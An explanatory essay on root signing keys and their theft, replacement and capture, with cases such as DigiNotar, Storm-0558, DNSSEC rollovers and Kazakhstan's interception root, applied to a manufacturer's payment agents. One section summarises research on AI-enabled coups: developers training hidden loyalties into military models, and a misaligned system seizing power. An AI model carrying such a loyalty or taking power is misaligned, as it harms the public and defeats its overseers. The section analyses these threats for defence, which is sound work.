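In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and eventually controlled all the servers that issued its certificates. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on the break-in, shows that DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware modules. Staff had left modules activated so that routine signing could run automatically, which let the intruder sign without copying a key.

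DigiNotar noticed some false certificates on 19 July, revoked those it found and didn't warn the public. It missed one for google.com, which the intruder had created on 10 July. In late August an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. The warning appeared because DigiNotar wasn't on Chrome's built-in list of the authorities Google used for its own sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after its creation. Fox-IT counted at least 531 false certificates. Browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had sent DigiNotar requests to check whether the google.com certificate was still valid. The intruder had also tampered with logs, so nobody could be sure they had found everything the intruder signed. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots, the Dutch government took over its operations, and the company went bankrupt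 in September.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, had stolen a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's software let the same key sign tokens for business and government accounts. The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

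The known intrusions began in mid-May 2023. The State Department noticed them a month later because it paid for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft replaced the key and blocked tokens signed with it by early July, but it never established how the intruders got it. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it had stopped replacing these keys after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, so the old key was still in service when the intruders used it.

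A certificate authority can issue unauthorized certificates without any theft. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Cloudflare (2025), in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, reported no evidence of misuse. Microsoft's software accepted Fina's certificates by default, but the other main browsers didn't. Fina revoked the certificates, and Microsoft moved to block them.

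All 12 certificates were in public logs, but the problem came to light only in September 2025, on a public mailing list, about a year and a half after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare monitored the logs, but its system didn't send alerts for certificates for this address.

The fourth case concerns the keys that processors use for attestation. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which showed that someone with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to extract these keys from current Intel and AMD systems. With the keys, the researchers produced attestations that passed as genuine. Nobody has reported victims, but this is weak evidence of safety, since a forged attestation looks like a real one. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist such physical attacks. An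 agent's manufacturer can therefore trust an attestation from a rented machine only as much as it trusts the people who have physical access to that machine.

In the first three cases, an internet user, a customer and readers of a mailing list found the full problem, which the owner of the signing key had not. Each had a record to compare with the signature, such as a browser's built-in list, mailbox logs or a public list of certificates.

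### Transparency logs

A transparency log is meant to make this comparison routine. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specifies the version for web certificates. An authority submits each certificate to a public log, and relying parties reject certificates without evidence of logging. If a thief issues a certificate with R's key, relying parties will therefore reject it unless it has been logged, where the manufacturer can see it.

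The log arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree*. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash remains. This last hash, called the tree head, depends on every entry in the log, and the operator signs it.

In this example, a log holds four certificates whose hashes are 14, 52, 9 and 33. To keep the numbers small, the toy hash of a pair is the remainder when 2 × (left hash) + 3 × (right hash) is divided by 101. This hash is far too weak for real use.

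- Left pair: 2 × 14 + 3 × 52 = 184, remainder 83
- Right pair: 2 × 9 + 3 × 33 = 117, remainder 16
- Tree head: 2 × 83 + 3 × 16 = 214, remainder 12

Suppose I's certificate is the third entry. To prove this to the supplier, the log sends an *inclusion proof* consisting of two numbers, 33 and 83, with their positions in the tree. The supplier hashes its own copy of the certificate and gets 9. It combines 9 with 33 to get 16, then combines 83 with 16 to get 12, which matches the signed tree head. If the certificate's hash were 10 instead, the same steps would give 18 and the proof would fail.

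The supplier doesn't need the other certificates. Each doubling of the log adds one number to the proof, so the proof for a log with a million entries contains about 20 numbers.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log's operator has only added entries. Suppose four more certificates arrive and the hash of the new half is 40. Then 2 × 12 + 3 × 40 = 144, and the new tree head is 43, the remainder after dividing by 101. Anyone who saved the old head, 12, can ask for the 40 and repeat the calculation. If the operator had removed or changed one of the first four certificates, the result would not match the new head, unless the operator had found another set of entries with the same hash. Finding such a set is easy with this toy hash function but infeasible with a real one.

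Neither proof shows that a certificate *should* exist. *Monitors* are programs that read every new entry and alert the owners of names they are set to watch for. Fina's certificates appeared in a working log, but nobody acted on them. Monitoring is easier for the manufacturer than for Cloudflare because a log of R's own signatures would gain only two entries a year, so a third should prompt someone to investigate.

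Authority I signs a certificate for each purchasing agent every day, so software has to monitor the log at that level by comparing each new entry with I's internal record of requests. If the manufacturer doesn't want competitors to see how many agents it runs, it could let only its suppliers and auditors read the log, but then fewer people would be checking it.

Someone who steals only the log's key can't sign certificates for the manufacturer's agents, because that requires R's or I's key. A thief who also has one of those keys can keep two versions of the log. He shows the supplier a tree head that covers his false certificate and shows the manufacturer one that doesn't. Both tree heads have valid signatures, and each version of the log is internally consistent.

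Comparing tree heads reveals whether a log has shown different entries to different parties, because one log can't have two different heads for the same number of entries. Every day, the supplier and the manufacturer could exchange the heads they have seen. A log can also send each head to independent *witnesses*, who check that it extends the last one and add their own signatures. Relying parties can then refuse a head with too few witness signatures. If the log's signing key is stolen, the operator should close the log at the last head that several outsiders agree on, copy the entries up to that point into a new log with a new key, and treat everything later as suspect.

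### Replacing a key that is still safe

Owners also replace root keys that nobody has stolen, because hardware ages and algorithms weaken. In a planned change, the owner can sign the new key with the old one. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007, RFC 5011) specifies how *resolvers*, the programs that look up internet names, can follow such a change automatically.

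StJohns suggests having two trusted keys at all times, an active key A and a stand-by key B that stays locked away. To retire A, the owner does the following:

1. Generate a third key, C, and add it to the published list of keys.
2. Mark A as revoked and sign the list with both A and B.
3. Start using B as the active key. Resolvers stop trusting A as soon as they see the signed revocation, but they don't trust C yet.
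4. Keep C on the list for at least 30 days. A resolver accepts it after that time, once it has seen another valid list that includes C.

The 30-day waiting period limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose someone steals A and publishes a list with his own key X, signed by A. If resolvers accepted X at once, revoking A afterwards wouldn't remove X. The waiting period gives the owner time to revoke A before resolvers accept X. Resolvers drop a waiting key if the owner revokes every key that validated it, and they restart the timer if they receive a valid list without it. A thief would therefore have to control what a resolver receives for 30 days. StJohns admits that a determined attacker might manage this against a single resolver.

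Revoking a key requires a signature from the key itself. Otherwise, a thief who stole one key could remove another by publishing a list without it. With *N* trusted keys, the owner can recover from the theft of *N* − 1. If all *N* are stolen, someone has to update every resolver by other means.

Owners should allow much more than 30 days before they rely on a new key alone. In an Internet-Draft, Hardaker calculates the minimum wait and concludes that it is "much longer than intuition would suggest". An attacker can keep replaying the last key list that omits the new key until that list's signature expires. Signatures for the DNS root last 21 days, so a resolver's 30-day timer might not start until they have passed. Adding the 30 days and one more for the resolver's next check gives 52 days, and the owner also needs a safety margin.

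The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, has no waiting period and requires more signatures instead. Each version of its root file lists the root keys and a threshold, and a new version needs enough signatures to meet both the old version's threshold and its own. If version 1 requires two keys and version 2 requires three, at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones must sign version 2. The old keys' signatures authorise the change, while the new keys' signatures show that their holders can use them, which stops an owner from locking everyone out by listing a key that nobody has.

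A client that has been switched off for years still has an old root file. It downloads each later version in turn, checking the two thresholds and accepting only the next version number each time. It checks the expiry date of only the last file. An attacker who controls the server can withhold new versions only until the client's current file expires.

| | StJohns's method | The Update Framework |
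| --- | --- | --- |
| Who introduces a new key | Any one trusted key | A threshold of old keys and a threshold of new ones |
| Waiting period | At least 30 days | None |
| What a thief with one old key can do | Add his own key, if the owner doesn't react in time | Nothing to the root, if the threshold is two or more |
| What happens to a client that was offline | It may miss the change and need a fresh delivery | It catches up one version at a time |

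The manufacturer would do better with the second method. Its suppliers' software might run only when there is an invoice to check, and an owner with a few dozen partners can't count on noticing a theft within 30 days. The threshold also fits the proposal to split control of R across five cards and require three signatures.

### The DNS root changes its key

The DNS root has now been through two such changes. The first was planned for October 2017. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that a new reporting feature, which resolvers use to signal the keys they trust, was producing strange results. Some resolvers reported keys that had never existed in the root, and some addresses reported the new key at one time and only the old key at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address. The managers postponed the change for a year to investigate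 and to contact operators and software developers who weren't ready. It went ahead in October 2018 with a few disruptions.

The current change has this timetable, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 11 January 2025 | The managers publish KSK-2024 beside the old key, KSK-2017 |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that follow RFC 5011 begin to trust it |
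| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 starts signing and KSK-2017 stops |
| 11 January 2027 | The managers publish KSK-2017 as revoked |
| 22 March 2027 | They remove KSK-2017 from the directory |

The managers allowed 638 days between publishing the new key and relying on it. Among resolvers that report which keys they trust, the share trusting KSK-2024 rose sharply in February 2025, as the 30-day observation period ended, and passed 95% after about 500 days. Any resolver without the key by October 2026 would fail to look up names. Wessels and Arends advised administrators to check that automatic updates were on and that the resolver software had permission to write to the directory where it stores keys. Without that permission, a resolver can observe the new key for the full 30 days and then fail to save it.

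KSK-2024 took over at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had been completed as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN was assessing reports of problems with some systems. The revocation is due in January.

Removing an old key is harder than introducing a new one. In July 2026, about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the first root key, KSK-2010, which its managers had revoked in January 2019 (Verisign, 2026). The managers published the revocation for ten weeks and then removed the key from the directory. A resolver set up later from an old disk image would never have received the revocation, which may explain some of these cases. This did no harm while nobody misused the old key, but if the managers had revoked it because of a theft, those resolvers would still be exposed.

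The DNS root will also be without a stand-by key for a while. IANA aims to publish each new key about two years before its first use, partly so that it can take over early in an emergency. But KSK-2017 is due to be revoked in January 2027, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the creation of the next key, KSK-2027, for 30 April 2027. KSK-2024 first appeared in the directory almost nine months after its creation, and resolvers needed another 30 days to trust it. If KSK-2027 follows the same pattern, the root will have only one trusted key from January 2027 until about February 2028. If that key were stolen, RFC 5011 could not be used to recover. The managers presumably think their safes make this risk acceptable, and they may be right, but a company with weaker safes shouldn't go without a stand-by key.

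Routine changes can go wrong too. During one on 5 May 2026, DENIC, which operates Germany's .de domain, distributed some invalid signatures, and resolvers that check signatures couldn't verify .de names for about three hours. DENIC had put a new signing system into service the month before, according to its *Analysis of the DNS outage on 5 May 2026* (2026). Microsoft suspended its key changes after a similar outage, and the Storm-0558 case shows the harm that can result. The manufacturer should instead practise the change on a test root every year, and keep the old key working until the new one has passed its tests.

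### Replacing a key that somebody has stolen

When a thief has R's only key, R can no longer introduce its successor, because the thief can sign an introduction for his own key and the supplier can't tell which is genuine. If he holds enough keys to meet the threshold in The Update Framework, he can publish a version 2 of the root metadata with his own keys while the owner publishes another version 2. Each client keeps whichever arrives first and rejects the other, since it will now accept only a version 3.

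Even if R's key has been stolen, the supplier should still obey one message signed with it, a request to stop trusting R. Either the manufacturer sent the request or a thief did, which would show that the key is stolen, and in both cases the supplier should stop trusting R. The supplier's software can therefore act on a signed revocation immediately, but it should never accept a replacement key that arrives in the same message. A thief could send a revocation to interrupt trade, but he would lose the use of the stolen key.

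The new root then has to reach everybody as the first one did, through a channel that the old key doesn't protect. Abley and colleagues describe their published file of root keys as a complement to RFC 5011 for this reason. RFC 5011 automatically passes trust from one key to the next, while the file can establish trust without an earlier key. When a key is no longer fit for use, IANA must give it an end date in the file, possibly one in the past, but this helps only those who download the file again.

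Software that matches keys by fingerprint can also overlook a revocation. In the DNS, software computes a key's fingerprint from a record that includes the revocation mark, so revoking a key changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one the resolver stored. Abley and colleagues warn that careless matching can leave a relying party with the wrong set of anchors.

The manufacturer's update server has a similar weakness. If its certificate chains to R, as SPIFFE allows, a thief with R's key can issue his own certificate for the server and distribute any keys he likes. The supplier should be able to turn off automatic updates for a single partner, and at least one person should know where to find the switch.

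### When the algorithm fails

If someone finds a practical way to forge RSA signatures, every root that uses RSA is compromised at once, including the stand-by keys kept in safes, even if no key has been stolen. The DNS root's October change from KSK-2017 to KSK-2024 would not help, because both keys use RSA (algorithm number 8).

Two developments have made this more than a theoretical worry. The first is the set of unpublished discoveries behind the NSA's advisory. The second concerns the replacements, since the main post-quantum standards are based on mathematical structures called lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices, including a faster quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that British officials regard the two developments as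 unrelated.

The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that a panel of cryptographers found the lattice result has not broken the US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST said on 3 December, in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

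Moving away from RSA is the right advice for the manufacturer, but with ML-DSA alone, R would still depend on a single mathematical assumption, this time about lattices. R could have two keys, one for ML-DSA and one for SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends on hash functions. If suppliers require both signatures, a forger has to break both schemes. SLH-DSA signatures take up nearly 8 kilobytes or more. That hardly matters for a root that signs twice a year, though it would be a nuisance for an agent that signs all day.

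An RSA root key has to be replaced while RSA is still secure. Today, the manufacturer can use its RSA key to sign a post-quantum replacement, but once RSA signatures can be forged, an attacker could sign a fake replacement the same way. The manufacturer would then have to phone every supplier to confirm the new key, and every other company with an RSA root would have to call its own suppliers that same week.

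A break also casts doubt on earlier signatures. In 2028, a forger could backdate a payment order to 2026 and give it a signature as good as the real ones. Transparency logs help because their trees depend on hashes. If the manufacturer adds a hash of each order to a log now, and the supplier and an auditor save the tree heads, they can later prove that an order existed before the break, even though its signature no longer proves anything.

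### An emergency plan for the manufacturer

The manufacturer should create a stand-by root key on a different maker's hardware and leave it with its law firm. Each supply contract should include the fingerprints of both R's key and the stand-by key. Suppliers would then already have the next root's fingerprint from a source that a thief with R's key can't change. They shouldn't accept anything signed with the stand-by key until the manufacturer activates it by phone.

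The company also has to decide in advance how much suspicion justifies stopping payments. Suppose a day's suspension costs $5,000 in overtime and late fees, and a thief could take $250,000 in a day. Suspending R is then worthwhile if the chance of a real theft is above 5,000 / 250,000, or 2%. Because 2% is far short of proof, the head of security should be able to suspend R without anyone else's approval, even though replacing R takes more than one person.

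When the alarm comes, the order of the steps matters:

1. Phone the bank and every supplier and ask them to reject everything that chains to R. Whoever takes the call should ring back on the number in the contract, because a fraudster can announce a false emergency too.
2. Stop the manufacturer's own agents, which also accept R, and hold their outgoing payments at the gateway.
3. Copy the logs of the hardware modules, the issuing authority and the agents to a machine outside the company's network, before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
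4. Find out how the thief reached the key, at least well enough to know that the stand-by key isn't exposed to the same fault.
5. Activate the stand-by root, use it to certify a new issuing authority with a new key, and publish a new version of the one-page statement.
6. Have each supplier read back the new root's fingerprint and delete R. Then send a harmless test order that chains to R and confirm that the supplier's software refuses it.
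7. Resume payments to each supplier that passes the test, with lower limits for the first week.
8. Tell all partners in writing what happened, when it may have begun and what the company still doesn't know. Create another stand-by key.

The test in step 6 is there because some resolvers still trust a key from 2010. A supplier that adds the new root but forgets to delete R is as exposed as before, and its genuine business won't reveal the mistake because it will all run smoothly.

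### Which past actions to re-examine

The review should cover the period from the last moment at which somebody can show the key was safe to the moment the last supplier deleted R. The dates on which suppliers received the certificates help to set this period, unlike the dates inside the certificates, which the thief chooses.

Suppose witnesses last saw both modules in sealed bags on 4 January 2027, and a supplier reports an unknown certificate on 20 March. That is 75 days. At 200 payments a day, the agents made 15,000 payments in that time, too many for people to read. The company should take them in this order:

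| Past action | What to check |
| --- | --- |
| Payments the bank hasn't settled and goods still in transit | Stop them first, then compare them with the purchase records |
| Changes to suppliers' account numbers, spending limits, trust stores and software | Compare them with a backup from before 4 January |
| Orders accepted through a certificate that isn't on the manufacturer's list | Treat them as false, along with everything further down the same chain |
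| Actions by genuine agents at the request of another agent | Follow the request back to the person or agent that started it |
| Confidential information that agents sent out | Identify the recipients and warn whoever it concerns |

The second row comes early because those changes remain in place after the stolen key is replaced. If the thief's false purchasing agent changed a supplier's bank account number in February, S will still be paying the thief in April, even though the new root is sound.

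The case in the fourth row is the easiest to miss. The false agent could have asked the genuine P to approve an invoice. P's signature, its certificate and everything above it would be on the manufacturer's list, so a search for unknown certificates would find nothing. This is a reason to record every delegation and request, signed by both sides, as well as the final order.

Software can compare all 15,000 payments with the certificate list and the purchase records within minutes. People can then review the mismatches and the large payments. Reviewing the 750 large payments, at ten a day and ten minutes each, would take 125 hours, or about a week's work for three people.

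All this depends on logs the thief hasn't edited. In *KYA*, Quadri (2026) describes an open-source system that links the records of agents' actions in a chain. Each record has a code that depends on the one before, so a later change breaks the chain. The system handled about 1,800 operations a second in tests. But the codes are computed with a secret key that the operator holds, and Quadri assumes the operator is trustworthy. A thief who breaks into the manufacturer and finds that key can rewrite the records and compute new codes for them. Quadri plans to add attestation by an outside notary. Until then, the manufacturer could send the latest code to its auditor every evening, so that the auditor could detect any later change to the records up to that point.

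The supplier should also keep its own copies of the orders it received, because if it released $48,000 of goods on a forged order, the two companies will disagree about who pays. The simplest rule for the supply contract is that the manufacturer bears the loss on orders the supplier accepted before the phone call, and the supplier bears it on orders accepted afterwards.

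## Guarding against capture of the root authority

The emergency plan starts with phone calls between people who all want the thief stopped, so it wouldn't help the supplier if the manufacturer itself were the problem. Suppose the manufacturer is close to bankruptcy and its chief executive wants more stock to sell before the creditors arrive. Two of the three officers who may sign with R certify a new issuing authority, and one of its agents sends the supplier a payment order for $48,000 that the manufacturer knows its bank won't honour. The root key has never left its safe, the new certificate is on the manufacturer's list, and the finance director confirms the order if the supplier phones to check.

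In a *capture*, the authorised holders of a root key use it for purposes other than the ones relying parties trusted it for. Most defences against theft can't detect this, because they compare what the root signed with what the key's holders intended, and in a capture the holders intended the signature. Relying parties therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the holders' word.

Outside pressure on a root isn't always capture. If a court publicly orders the manufacturer to revoke a fraudulent agent, R is still doing what its partners expect. A secret order to certify a false agent is capture from their point of view, even if it is lawful.

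### Routes to capture

A government can order an authority to sign something and may forbid the authority from telling anyone. The government can also order relying parties to accept a root it controls.

Insiders may not have to break any rule to capture the root authority. Splitting control of R among the three executives who may sign with it doesn't protect against an order from the chief executive, to whom all three report.

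A change of ownership is easy to overlook because the key's fingerprint stays the same and no software raises an alarm. Whoever buys the manufacturer also gets R, along with the acceptance of every supplier that trusted the previous owner. Browsers can take months or years to remove an authority, according to Qurium's *Kazakhstan imposes users to install government controlled certificate*, which mentions Mozilla's action against the spy firm DarkMatter and a Chinese state authority. The supply contract should end the supplier's acceptance of R on the day control of the manufacturer changes, unless the supplier renews it.

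If a committee governs the root, its voting rules determine how many members an outsider must win over. Three votes can be enough in a committee of nine that needs five members present and decides by a majority of those present. OpenAgenet has a broadly similar committee. A captured Root could also favour some agents without rejecting any. In Xu's design, the Root controls the tags that Discovery nodes use to match and rank agents, so changing the tags might push a competitor's agent down the search results.

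### Kazakhstan's state root

In November 2015, Kazakhstan changed its communications law to require internet providers to use a "national security certificate" on traffic to and from foreign sites. It also asked Mozilla to accept a state root. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and it feared that the state would use the root to intercept traffic. The government dropped its plan after several organisations sued (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020, *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan*).

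On 17 July 2019 it tried again, this time through the users. Providers told customers, some by text message, to install a government root on every phone and computer. The interception then worked like this:

1. A customer tried to reach a site such as google.com.
2. Equipment on the network of Kazakhtelecom, the largest provider, answered in the site's place with a certificate that led up to the state root.
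3. The customer's browser accepted the certificate, because the customer had installed that root.
4. The equipment decrypted the traffic, so the state could read it, and passed it on to the real site.

Sundara Raman and colleagues found that 37 of the 10,000 most popular domains triggered Kazakhstan's interception. Google ran 20 of them and seven belonged to Facebook-affiliated services, which suggests that the purpose was surveillance, not security as the government claimed. When the researchers connected to 6,736 servers in Kazakhstan, the equipment intercepted 7% of the connections from North America and 24% of those from inside the country. Customers didn't strictly have to install the root certificate, but most of the affected sites use a setting that prevents browsers from bypassing certificate errors, so customers without the certificate couldn't reach them.

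The system ran on and off for 21 days. The government called it a pilot and stopped it on 7 August, but *Freedom on the Net 2020* (Freedom House, 2020) notes that the law stayed in force. Firefox and Chrome then blocked the root, even on devices whose owners had installed it. When providers began promoting a government root again in 2020, *Continuing to Protect our Users in Kazakhstan* (Erwin and Wilson, 2020) announced that Mozilla, Apple, Google and Microsoft would block it.

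However, a state can make a new root in minutes. Mozilla's *Add another regenerated version of the Kazakhstan MITM root to OneCRL* (2021) records that Mozilla added another version to its blocklist in June 2021, under the label "Kazakhstan MITM (#7)". OONI's *Kazakhstan*, which draws on tests by volunteers, reports that interception between 2021 and 2024 occurred on at least 19 networks, affected at least 14 domains and used certificates from four different roots. When a browser rejects such a certificate, it shows an error, so the interception blocks the site without exposing the traffic.

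Companies outside Kazakhstan could protect users because they controlled the browsers' trust stores and were willing to overrule both the government and the users' own settings. Transparency logs would not have prevented the interception, because browsers don't require logging for roots that users install themselves. The interception was no secret anyway, since the providers had announced it by text message.

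### The dispute over Article 45

That is a lot of power for a few companies, and the European Union has tried to limit it. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation created *qualified website authentication certificates*, which name the organisation behind a website. National bodies supervise the companies that issue them. Few websites adopted the certificates, and in 2021 the European Commission proposed a revised regulation whose Article 45 would make browsers recognise them and display the names.

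The dispute became heated in 2023, when a draft leaked. By 8 November, 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed an open letter against it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Rules for Digital Identities and Trust Services Face Backlash* (2023). They worried mainly about interception, because any authority that a browser accepts can certify any website, including one that uses a different authority, as Last Chance for eIDAS's *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?* explains. A government that controlled a single approved issuer could therefore intercept traffic across Europe, as Kazakhstan did at home, and browsers would no longer be free to block it.

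Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) objects that the article would make it harder for browsers to enforce security requirements. The Internet Governance Project's *Fragmenting the web* (2023) adds that a bad root damages browser makers' own business, so their interests are close to those of their users, and that they need the freedom to apply their own standards.

Supporters saw the dispute as being about who makes the rules. European Signature Dialog (2023), an industry group, argued that browsers should show who owns a website and shouldn't override European law with their own policies. Last Chance for eIDAS (2023) reports that the Commission told journalists there was "no risk of government spying". The campaign replied that the industry group's members make money from the certificates in question. That is a fair point, but some browser makers also run certificate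 authorities, and an authority that browser makers reject has nowhere to appeal. A decision by Google forced Taiwan's government to find a second certificate issuer for its websites.

The European Union adopted the final text in April 2024. Its main provisions are:

- Browsers must recognise qualified certificates and display the identity data in a user-friendly way.
- Nobody may add mandatory requirements for these certificates beyond those in the regulation.
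- If a browser maker has substantiated concerns about a security breach, it may take precautions against particular certificates, but it must notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's holder.
- The supervisor investigates. If it doesn't withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it must ask the browser maker to end the precautions.

Recital 65, in the explanatory part of the regulation, adds that browser makers remain free to secure connections and check domain names with whatever technology they think best. This answers much of the criticism, although a recital can't override an article.

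A 2025 technical standard describes two designs for using qualified certificates, which identify the organisation behind a website. In the one-certificate design, the qualified certificate also secures the connection, so its issuer must be in the browser's own trust store as well as on a national list. In the two-certificate design, an ordinary certificate secures the connection and the qualified one only identifies the organisation. A captured issuer in this design could put the wrong company's name on a website, but it couldn't use the qualified certificate to read anyone's traffic.

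For *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (2025), Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues reviewed the controversy and interviewed 15 experts from both sides. They note that several prominent arguments were about the draft and that many still depend on how the EU implements the law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) adopts the standard with both designs, repeats the promise of freedom for browsers, and applies from 6 January 2027.

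If browsers can insist on two certificates, the final law looks much safer than the critics feared in 2023. Its weak point is the last of the four provisions, which lets a supervisor ask a browser to drop its precautions. That supervisor belongs to the state that approved the issuer, and the same state may be the one misusing the issuer.

### Seizing power through AI models

A captured R could cost its partners a lot of money. The developer of an AI model has an authority of a different kind, because its training largely determines whose instructions the model follows. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group in control of sufficiently advanced models could use them to take over a country, even an established democracy. The argument, which Davidson also discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), rests on four premises:

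1. Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing.
2. AI systems will become able to do those people's work.
3. The systems will obey whoever controls them, including in cases where many people would refuse.
4. A few people will control the most capable systems.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the army later installs. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and strategy to gain power step by step.

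A hidden loyalty built into a military AI model is a clear example of a captured anchor. An army's software could correctly verify that the model came from the developer and that nobody had altered it since, but these checks would not reveal the loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse by anyone, including their own executives, to audit models for hidden loyalties, and to share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

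The third premise is open to doubt, since developers concede that their models don't always follow instructions. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt such a coup would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily use humans to check it, which would also make it easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. The safeguards are still needed if the AI might end up in charge instead of the plotters, and that risk gives would-be plotters a reason to support them.

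The second premise is about the future, because every army still needs soldiers. So there is time to agree on rules, but an AI's hidden loyalty might have to be caught during training, years before anyone could exploit it.

The safeguards also have problems. Sharing a powerful model with more parties makes a monopoly less likely, but more people could then misuse the model. If models must never assist a coup, somebody has to define a coup. During a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and a model that refuses the wrong side's orders could help decide the outcome. Whoever writes the definition therefore has some of the power the rule was supposed to limit. Publishing the definition well before any crisis would help, since outsiders could object before anyone knows which side it will favour.

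### Limits, separate decisions and witnesses

The simplest remedy is to limit the root's powers, and it is the only one that works even if no one notices the capture. The two-certificate design limits them for websites, and the supplier limits them by accepting R only for names under manufacturer.example. OpenAgenet's Root doesn't carry the messages between agents, so capturing it wouldn't by itself let anyone read them.

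Organisations can also separate the people who decide from the people who sign. The manufacturer's audit committee could publish each decision to certify a new issuing authority, and the officers would sign only what the committee had published. A supplier's software could then reject a certificate that has no matching published decision. An outsider would have to capture both groups, which is harder if different people appoint them. The separation adds little protection if the chief executive chooses the officers and dominates the committee.

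Witnesses make it harder to keep a capture secret. A transparency log does this for certificates. For an agent's powers, Qin and colleagues propose a public hash of everything an agent is authorised to do, which changes whenever the operator widens the agent's authority. Partners could then see that the manufacturer had given P new powers, and ask why. But Qin and colleagues leave open how to govern the operator, and capture happens at that level.

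The Kazakhstan case shows that visibility helps only if somebody can refuse, and a supplier that gets 60% of its orders from the manufacturer probably won't delete R. Such a supplier should keep a second way of trading, such as invoices that people approve by phone, and use it one day a year to check that it still works. The manufacturer should similarly prepare for trouble with the developer of S's model. It could test S on another company's model every few months, behind the same gateway, and record what breaks.

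### How many roots have to fail

A browser accepts a website's certificate from any one of the authorities in its trust store. Assume that there are 100 of them, and that each has a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, through theft, capture or error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.394

or about 39%. Suppose instead that a relying party has three roots and acts only when at least two agree. A false approval then requires two failures in the same year:

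3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ ≈ 0.000075

or about 0.0075%. The 0.5% is only an assumption, but the gap between the two results would be large for any similar figure.

A captured root can also refuse to approve something genuine. If a rule requires *k* of *n* roots to agree, an attacker must capture *k* of them to force a false approval and *n* − *k* + 1 to block a genuine one. The table assumes that a failed root can wrongly approve as well as wrongly refuse.

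| Rule | Yearly chance of a false approval | Yearly chance of a blockage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One root | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Any one of 100 | 39% | Practically zero |
| Both of two | 0.0025% | 1.0% |
| Any two of three | 0.0075% | 0.0075% |

These figures are too good for most real systems, because roots, like the holders of a split key, often fail for a common reason. A court order can reach every root in one country. Three roots may run the same signing software, or one investor may buy two of them. Suppose a fifth of each root's 0.5% comes from a cause that would affect all three at once. The chance of a false approval under the two-of-three rule is then

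0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.004² × 0.996 + 0.004³) ≈ 0.00105

or about 0.105%, which is 14 times higher than before. It is still only about a fifth of the risk with a single root, but nearly all of what remains comes from the shared cause. The four Kazakh roots that OONI found have separate keys, but they presumably served the same government, so they should count as one.

Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy from several providers depends on the same distinction. An army that buys robots from three makers has about three times the chance of getting some robots with a hidden loyalty as one that buys from a single maker. It is safer overall only if one maker's robots can't succeed against the other two-thirds, or if critical actions require systems from two makers to agree.

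Requiring roots to agree also takes time and money. Suppose each root is unreachable 1% of the time. A rule that needs both of two roots then fails about 2% of the time. Adding a third root and requiring any two to agree cuts that to 0.03%. If each root's staff answer 30% of requests within ten minutes, at least two of the three roots will answer that quickly for only about 22% of requests. Somebody also has to audit each extra root, renew its contracts and practise replacing its key.

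### The case for a single root

A single root has advantages. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation that governs every agent in a system has "unilateral reach over the whole", which it loses once it shares governance with others. If S starts paying the wrong people at 3 p.m., the manufacturer can stop it at once, without having to contact another company. When something goes wrong, everyone knows who was responsible. Two root authorities may each assume that the other has checked the details, and they may spend months arguing about who should pay for the loss.

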